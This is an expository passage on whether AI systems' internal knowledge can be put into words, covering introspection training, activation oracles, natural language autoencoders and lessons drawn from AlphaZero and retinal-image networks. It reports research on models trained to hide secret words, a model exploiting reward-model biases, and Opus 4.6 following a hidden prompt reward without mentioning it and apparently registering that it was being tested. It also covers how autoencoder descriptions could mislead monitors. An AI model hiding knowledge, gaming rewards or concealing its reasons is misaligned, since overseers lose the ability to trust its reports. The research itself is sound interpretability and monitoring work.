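Without an adapter, the models did worse than chance. The improved adapter helped a lot, but for Gemma it was barely better than always giving the same answer. When the categories were new but the models were familiar, the probe did better on average than either adapter. With an adapter, a model can also describe what changed, which a probe can't do, and in every comparison these descriptions were better than those the models gave without an adapter. Still, reporting side effects seems much harder than reporting a deliberately added habit.

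### Does training reveal self-knowledge or add it?

A little training should make many kinds of knowledge reportable if it only elicits self-knowledge that models already have. If training adds a new skill, developers may have to provide examples for each kind of knowledge.

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their adapters mostly reveal knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance, which suggests that the information was already accessible. Lindsey also found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection experiments and that versions trained to avoid refusing did better, so the reluctant models could evidently do more than they had shown.

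But a small adapter can add a new skill as well as reveal an existing one. Bozoukov and colleagues used an equally small add-on to give a model a new preference for risk. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that training added a new skill. When they trained only how the model answered, and left its processing of the earlier text unchanged, its reports did not follow changes to the neuron at all. The model first had to learn to pass the neuron's activation on to the place where it wrote its report.

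Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suggest a third possibility, that a model can already put preferences into words but may store new ones where this ability can't reach them. They repeated the experiment with characters' random preferences on Qwen3-32B, training it only on choices and never on reports. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended preferences was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, respectively.

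The researchers removed the fine-tuned changes from one layer after another and found that the preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. They then tested whether location matters using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which had learned to choose well but not to report accurately. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. This supports the idea that the model already had a way to report preferences but could use it only on preferences stored early enough in the network.

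Atkinson and colleagues tested whether choices and reports rely on the same parts of the network in models that report accurately. They studied 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair made good choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of its newest add-on contributed to choices and to reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 would mean the patterns were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

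The researchers confirmed this by switching off all but the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The inaccurate models needed 8–12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect.

People can use this method without understanding the report, which would help if a model described something they couldn't check. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet be used to determine whether a particular model's report is accurate. Some models reported accurately even though their choices and reports had little in common. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer by a separate route. If its preferences later changed, its reports might stay the same.

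## Can a second model put a network's internal states into words?

Researchers can train a second model, called a verbalizer, to read a model's activations and describe them in ordinary language, instead of training the first model to report on itself. This approach can be used even if the first model can't or won't describe its own states. But a verbalizer is also a language model, so it can make things up.

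### Asking questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers that answer questions. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it interprets. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. The researchers record the original model's activations while it processes a film review, for example, and add them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders. The oracle answers without seeing the review.

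Oracles learned to do this from about a million examples of three kinds:

- A model follows instructions that the oracle can't see, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about them.
- The oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true.
- The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

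In training, the answers always came from the text around the activations. The researchers then tested whether oracles could find information stored only in a model's weights. They used 20 models that another team had fine-tuned to play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. With a model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. Oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tasks, even when the alternatives also included methods that prompt the model.

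Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and weren't trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles and found that simply rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian might say yes just because that sounds plausible.

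### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't need questions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it. Here the compressed form is a passage of English. The method uses two fine-tuned copies of the model under study, and each round of training works like this:

1. The model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token in one layer.
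2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.
4. A computer measures the error. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

This procedure doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read many snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They fine-tuned both copies on these guesses before the main training, then penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from that style.

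If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, the loss that training tries to reduce is the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers convert this to a score called the fraction of variance explained. It compares the loss with the error from ignoring the description and always answering with the average activation, *h̄*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

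Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.5. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.3) for the first, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. If it produces (0.1, 0.6) for the second, the squared error is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. The loss is the average of these errors, 0.15, so the score is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always guessing the average would score 0.

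After learning from Claude's guesses, autoencoders typically scored 0.3–0.4. The main training raised this to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

To test whether the descriptions capture anything that affects a model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the word "rabbit" internally before it begins this line. The autoencoder's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit several times.

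The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor built one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and the researchers subtracted the first from the second to get a direction from rabbit to mouse. They added this direction to the model's activation at the line break, much as Lindsey had injected concepts, and let the model finish the poem.

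This worked about half the time. In one case, the new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but some of its lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too imprecise.

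The experiment shows that editing the description can predictably change the poem. It is weaker evidence that the original activation contained a plan, because pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" even if there was no plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code earlier in the prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations at the end of the code, then steered it with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, although the edit didn't specify which kind of number to choose. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce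 it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How much of a description is true?

Autoencoders often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

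They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens, since those were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to show whether any particular claim was true.

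Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could also develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. If they did, rewording a description should make the reconstruction much worse. But when the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the scores fell only slightly. The reconstruction therefore doesn't depend much on exact wording, at least when the meaning stays the same.

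Training can also target false claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used another model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

### Does rebuilding a state explain it?

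A description might be wrong about what the activation does even if all its claims about the text are true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. They imagine describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the words to find the right activation, in which case deleting the part about softening bad news would not change the score. Replacing that part with a false purpose, such as estimating the reader's social class, would matter only if the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

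Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, only the first phrase suggests how Texas comes into its reasoning. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both phrases the same score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no score based only on the rebuilt activation can guarantee that people will understand the description correctly. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "mouse" wherever it now writes "rabbit", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swapped the words back before reading. The rebuilt activations and the score would be identical, but anyone reading the descriptions would be misled.

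Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing checks make such a code unlikely in the autoencoders they tested. But Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which researchers began training an autoencoder with deliberately implausible descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as an ordinary autoencoder's 70%, but judges rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The ordinary autoencoder's rate was also low, at 7.6%.

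Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. They don't claim that reconstruction proves a description right. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

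Šekrst and Geld accept these checks but point out that they may be unavailable where people need them most. In some safety tests, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote that it did. As evidence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use and tended to become rarer when the tests were made more realistic. A state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would follow the same pattern, and the researchers could not check what the model believed.

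Šekrst and Geld propose a partial solution, suggested by the rabbit experiment. A researcher can edit the part of a description that says what a state is for. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the description predicts. This tests the explanation, which the score alone can't do. But Šekrst and Geld argue that the reward experiment doesn't show whether the state was a belief about rewards or a representation of the instructions.

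### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï tested how useful the descriptions are to a reader. A language model wrote short, true accounts of about 100 conversations, then wrote false versions of each that changed one or two claims. Another model, acting as the reader, had to pick the true account using only an autoencoder's description of one activation near the end of the conversation. The score was 0% if the description helped no more than one from a different conversation, and 100% if the reader always chose correctly.

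The descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while the conversation itself scored 92–100%. An activation oracle's answers scored 19%, but Denamganaï only asked it to "Describe this text", which is not the kind of question it was trained on. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account was about. They seem to convey the gist but lose most of the details that distinguish a true account from a similar false one.

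People could check claims about a conversation by reading it, so Denamganaï also tested whether a verbalizer's descriptions let readers tell if a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The prompt and answer alone don't show this, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. A probe, which is a much simpler tool than a verbalizer, found the information in the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of the information from them.

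### Do verbalizers add anything to the input text?

A verbalizer might infer what the model was reading and answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer on questions such as which currency the United States uses, and compared them with the same language models given the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six types of question.

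| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer fine-tuned to answer questions about activations | 64% | 61% |
| Verbalizer without fine-tuning | 38% | 27% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

The verbalizers did no better on average than models that had never seen the activations. The researchers also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations. On most question types, answering from this recovered text worked about as well as using the fine-tuned verbalizer. When a verbalizer had knowledge that the model under study lacked, it tended to answer from that knowledge. These tests therefore can't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the knowledge of the model under study.

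A fairer test uses facts that neither the text nor the verbalizer contains. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". An oracle had to use the model's activations to answer questions about that person, such as what her favourite food was. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. These rates are low, but the oracles must have read some of the facts from the activations.

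Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about a blogger's age, the period in which someone wrote a book and the native language of someone writing in English. The model answered either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations at a few points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions didn't reveal anything beyond what was in the text, but they did help Qwen3-8B report what seems to be tacit knowledge. However, the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions is also a language model, so it might have worked out part of the answer itself.

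### A verbalizer can have blind spots

Developers often need to examine a fine-tuned model, and training a new verbalizer for every version would be expensive. A verbalizer trained on the original model often works on the fine-tuned version. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for twelve models trained to hide a word in Taboo, autoencoders trained on the original models named the word in 14–27% of their descriptions.

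Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that oracles trained on the model that has the secret were worse at revealing it than oracles trained on the original model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

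Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, but something in the oracle's later layers kept it out of the answer. One possible reason is that traces of the word were present throughout training, so they never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. The oracle, too, failed to report information it contained, and a developer who relied on it might conclude that the model had no secret.

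More training doesn't necessarily make an autoencoder more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every performance measure improved during the first 100 rounds of the main training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about how the model solved maths problems. The verbalizer may have dropped this information to make room for details that helped rebuild the activation.

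### Why activations don't list what the weights contain

Oracles and autoencoders describe a model's activations at one moment, not everything its weights contain. When a model reads about a man grabbing a carrot, its activations may contain a plan to write "rabbit", but there is no reason for them to contain the place where Oasis played its first gig. That fact is stored in the weights and appears in the activations only when some input brings it into use. To find it with a verbalizer, someone would already need some idea of what to look for in order to choose a suitable input.

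A habit that affects a model's activations on almost every input is easier to find. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the original and fine-tuned models the same input, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had an autoencoder describe the difference in words. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the researchers didn't need to ask about the word or have the model write anything. But the method requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and it shows what fine-tuning changed rather than everything the model knows.

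An autoencoder's descriptions also depend on which layer it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model. It was much like the model that, with an introspection adapter, could report its habits but not its aim. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the network often mentioned reward-model biases, and an AI agent using this autoencoder could identify the aim without seeing the training data. Descriptions from one for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits but not the aim behind them.

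A learned procedure, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59, is even harder to put into words. A description of one activation might mention an intermediate result, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their method can't show how a model combines such results.

When a model can already state a fact, asking it usually works better than using an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues' fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, far more than the oracles could answer from the models' activations.

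## Can people learn what a network without language knows?

People can at least ask a language model what it knows. A program that plays board games or classifies medical images can't answer questions, and because it has never learned any words, researchers can't fine-tune a copy of it as a verbalizer. They have to get its knowledge some other way. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan set a demanding version of this task, which was to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go.

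### What would count as success?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. KataGo was the best publicly available Go program at the time. Filan thought that someone who knew everything KataGo knew could predict, without testing it, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as an opponent copying its moves. He thought such a person could also write a new program that played the same way without copying KataGo's weights.

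Other researchers proposed more exact tests and found problems with each. One test was to predict every move the program makes. This is harder than playing as well as the program does, just as copying everything a star basketball player does is harder than scoring as many points. It also requires knowledge that has little to do with Go, because a version retrained from different random starting weights might be just as strong but often choose different moves.

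Playing an even game against the program avoids this problem. But the program can calculate far more than a person, so someone might know everything it knows about Go and still lose.

A more lenient test required only a system that could correctly answer any question about a position as the program understands it, even if no single person held all the answers. But a chess endgame table, which lists the result of best play for every position with only a few pieces left, can already do something like this. It can show that White wins a given position without offering any general principle.

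Some critics objected that "know" had no clear meaning here, or that nobody could know everything the program knew without in effect being the program. The program might judge a position by 20,000 features, each multiplied by a number that just happens to predict winning well. There may be no shorter description of how it judges, which was Marr's worry about problems without a compact theory. Filan replied that finding a satisfactory definition of "know" was part of the challenge, and agreed that success would take a huge effort.

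Another suggestion was to compress the program's knowledge into a one-year course for professional players. This goal is more practical because a teacher can check whether the students have improved without first settling what it means for a program to know something.

### Looking for chess ideas that people lack

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search then explores how play might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nevertheless be predicted accurately from the network's activations.

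Strong chess networks may also represent things that people have no concept for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper layers. The deeper layers might use unfamiliar concepts, or they might hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

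Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such unfamiliar concepts and teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, and required that it be teachable to another player and help that player with new positions.

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Any concept that explained the better choice was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a vector *v* that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

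*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

Here *z*⁺ is the network's activation after a given number of moves in the preferred line, and *z*⁻ is its activation at the same point in the worse one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each activation had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would keep only the second number, where the two lines differ, and give scores of 5 and 3.

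Many vectors could satisfy these conditions. The researchers looked for the one whose numbers had the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This tends to set most of the numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. A vector of all zeros would also satisfy the conditions, but it would contain no information about the position. They also added worse lines that branched off later, which made a vector less likely to fit by chance. When a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

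### Filtering the candidates

Most of the vectors found this way were not useful for teaching, because they represented ideas people already had or applied to only one position. The researchers used two filters to remove them.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers found other positions that matched its vector. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of these positions, trained it to copy the finished version's moves in some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if this worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates.

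The researchers tested whether a concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from each set of directions, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better match regardless of how many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

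These filters have limits. A concept counts as new if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a sample of human games, but some players may have understood the idea without often getting to use it. A concept counts as teachable if an earlier version of the same program can learn it, but people might find it much harder to learn.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The researchers therefore tested the concepts on four of the world's best players, including current and former world champions. Each player studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept at each of three stages:

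1. The player looked for the best continuation in a set of positions.
2. The player saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated.
3. The player tried new positions that exemplified the same concepts.

The researchers never named or described a concept, or told the players which positions belonged together. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
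|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

All four players improved, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts. The puzzles after training may have been easier, although the researchers assigned them at random. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think this less likely for players who look for such moves all the time. They could have checked by having some grandmasters study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, a comparison they had already made with the early version of AlphaZero. They call the study a proof of concept.

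### What did the players learn?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn. AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move seemed to waste time, but the pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would have been losing.

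Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. They were surprised by how AlphaZero combined these ideas and in which positions. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before training and two afterwards.

The researchers tried to describe the concept, writing that it seems to involve using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit a lot of good chess, and they acknowledge that it may not capture the concept and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles have in common. They also mapped the concept's connections to known ones and found that it was related to gaining space and recapturing pieces. This gives some idea of its subject but isn't enough for a player to choose a move.

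The researchers used the vector to select examples, and the players got better at finding similar moves, but the study produced no statement of what AlphaZero knows. The players must have learned something general, since the later positions were new. It could have been the concept itself, a few useful patterns or a greater willingness to consider certain sacrifices. Psychologists have the same uncertainty about what people learn from letter strings generated by an artificial grammar.

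The results also don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The researchers chose concepts because they were teachable, considered only those that a single vector could represent, and tested 13 of them. Even after training, the players missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

### Telling a man's eye from a woman's

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from such a photograph, although eye specialists didn't know that men's and women's retinas looked different. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could identify which was the man's about 97% of the time.

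Later networks did this too, though not always as well. The network in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reached 93% on the same measure. The one in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reached only 80%, with 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients.

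Specialists suggested many possible cues, including the thickness of the optic nerve and traces of mascara. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off, which might leave a visible pattern in the retina. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tested whether their network needed that pattern. It didn't seem to, because it classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome, as female.

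They then slid a grey square across photographs to see where covering the image changed the network's answer. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye, mattered in 80% of 120 photographs. The centre of the macula, the area of sharpest vision, mattered in about half. Korot and colleagues also found signs that the centre of the macula matters. Their network was right about 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease in that area.

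Such a map shows where to look, but people still have to work out which feature matters there. Dieck and colleagues examined hundreds of photographs that their network had classified correctly and confidently, and noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels tended to differ between men and women. A Japanese team led by Takehiro Yamashita had already identified vessel angles by measuring features that doctors knew about. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas had a more oval disc and stronger green and blue colouring, and that one artery ran closer to the centre of vision. Given a young man and a young woman, a formula combining such measurements correctly identified which was which 77.9% of the time.

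### Teaching people the cues

Dieck and colleagues turned their discovery into an online quiz. A tutorial explained the vessel angle, and participants practised on 50 photographs with immediate feedback before taking a test on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, slightly better than guessing, and eye specialists did no better than anyone else. The best scored around 70%, while the network's accuracy was 82.9%. The researchers concluded that the network was using further cues that people hadn't identified and perhaps couldn't conceive of. Part of the gap could also arise because people judge small differences in angle less accurately than computers do.

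Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues had more success in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They used maps of which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but only as inspiration, and wrote down 14 specific hypotheses about how men's and women's eyes differ. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again on another 400. In men, the blood vessels were longer, with more branches and more junctions, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

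They then taught these differences to 26 eye specialists in a brief session. The specialists had been guessing before the session, and their scores improved by a very large 2.63 standard deviations after it. This figure isn't directly comparable to the quiz result, because it measures improvement relative to how much scores varied, not the share of photographs people got right. Learning several cues instead of one may have helped the specialists.

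The five differences exist in the eyes, but the network might not use all of them. To find out, researchers could edit the vessels in a photograph and check whether the network's answer changes. The cues a network uses can also depend on how researchers prepare the photographs. Dieck and colleagues' adjustments evened out the colours in theirs, and their network still did well without the colour differences Yamashita's team had found. Different networks may therefore have learned different things about the same eyes.

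The list of cues is probably still incomplete. A 2026 paper, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describes the features behind the networks' accuracy as elusive and compares them to the unexplained moves of chess and Go programs. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more optimistic. They argue in *Explainable AI* that scientists can learn from trained networks by combining explanation tools with causal reasoning.

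### Rules and examples

The specialists learned rules that someone else had worked out, as the novice chick sexers did from their instruction sheet, while the grandmasters received only examples.

A rule has the advantage that people can test it without the network. Delavari and colleagues discarded nine of their 14 hypotheses because new photographs didn't support them. Chess puzzles contain no claim that could be proved false, so a grandmaster who has learned an idea from them can find out where it stops working only by trying it in more positions, perhaps with AlphaZero's help.

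Examples can convey things that nobody has put into words, but they don't always work. The people who took the retina quiz saw 50 examples and a rule, and learned very little. The answer to each was just "male" or "female", which didn't show them what to look at. AlphaZero's solutions included the moves that followed, so an expert could often see what a strange move was for. One grandmaster explained that a quiet queen move stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn sacrifice.

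That explanation covers one move in one position. Researchers could check whether the players can also state in general terms what they learned by asking them to teach it to other grandmasters in words alone, then testing those grandmasters on new puzzles. Robert Mathews and colleagues did something similar with artificial grammars.

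## What does it cost to make distributed knowledge reportable?

AlphaZero's chess ideas reached grandmasters only after researchers had searched its network for concepts, thrown out nearly all of them and built puzzles around the rest. A system's knowledge can often be made reportable, but the work this takes is easy to overlook when asking whether the system "can" report it.

### Explicitness as a matter of price

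In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh describes computation as making implicit information explicit. He proposes measuring how explicit information is by how much computation a reader needs to extract it. For example, "the cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but someone who reads the first has to do a calculation to identify it.

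This makes explicitness a matter of degree that depends on the reader. Someone who has memorised the cubes sees the 5 at once. Putting information into words also doesn't always make it explicit. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical sentence meaning that officers whom other officers police also police officers, but few readers can work that out unaided.

An engineer can easily find out which country Paris belongs to by transposing the matrix that stores the capitals of France and Italy, but the network that contains the matrix cannot.

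Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) put a similar idea into mathematical form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with the prediction methods that a particular reader is able to use, which might include every possible program or only very simple ones. If a method gave the correct answer a probability of *p*, its surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. The reader's uncertainty is the average surprise of the best method available to them, and

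usable information = uncertainty without the evidence − uncertainty with the evidence

Suppose an army intercepts a coded message saying whether the enemy will attack tomorrow, and both answers are equally likely. Without the message, an analyst has one bit of uncertainty. An analyst who sees the message but can't break the code still has one bit of uncertainty, so the message provides no usable information. An analyst with the key gets the full bit. A third analyst, whose method is right 90% of the time, still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the message provides 0.53 bits of usable information. Standard information theory assumes unlimited computing power, so it assigns the message the same amount of information for all three.

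Decoding the message therefore creates usable information without adding to the message's content. Probes and verbalizers do something similar with activations. Early in OLMo 3 32B's training, a probe could identify from the activations which sentence researchers had altered, but the model couldn't. The same activations therefore contained a lot of usable information for the probe and almost none for the model.

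Usable information can also be much greater in one direction than in the other. Xu and colleagues give the example of cryptographic functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The reversal curse has a different cause, but someone who asks a model for a fact in the reverse direction faces the same difficulty.

The definition of usable information assumes that the reader has already found the best method available to them. It leaves out the work of finding that method, which usually takes examples with known answers. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in estimating usable information shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes about four times as many. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power could learn from some data. The measure excludes anything that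 looks random to that observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

### How long would a complete report be?

The work needed to report everything a network knows depends on how much the network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

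The largest open model that Li (2026) tested for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* has 1.6 trillion weights. We can convert its capacity into an amount of English text using Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter, or about six bits per word counting the space. An adult reads about 240 words a minute. The table shows the result for this model and for a much smaller one.

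| Weights | Capacity | Words of English | Time to read without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 29 billion bits | 4.8 billion | 38 years |
| 1.6 trillion | 5.8 trillion bits | 960 billion | 7,600 years |

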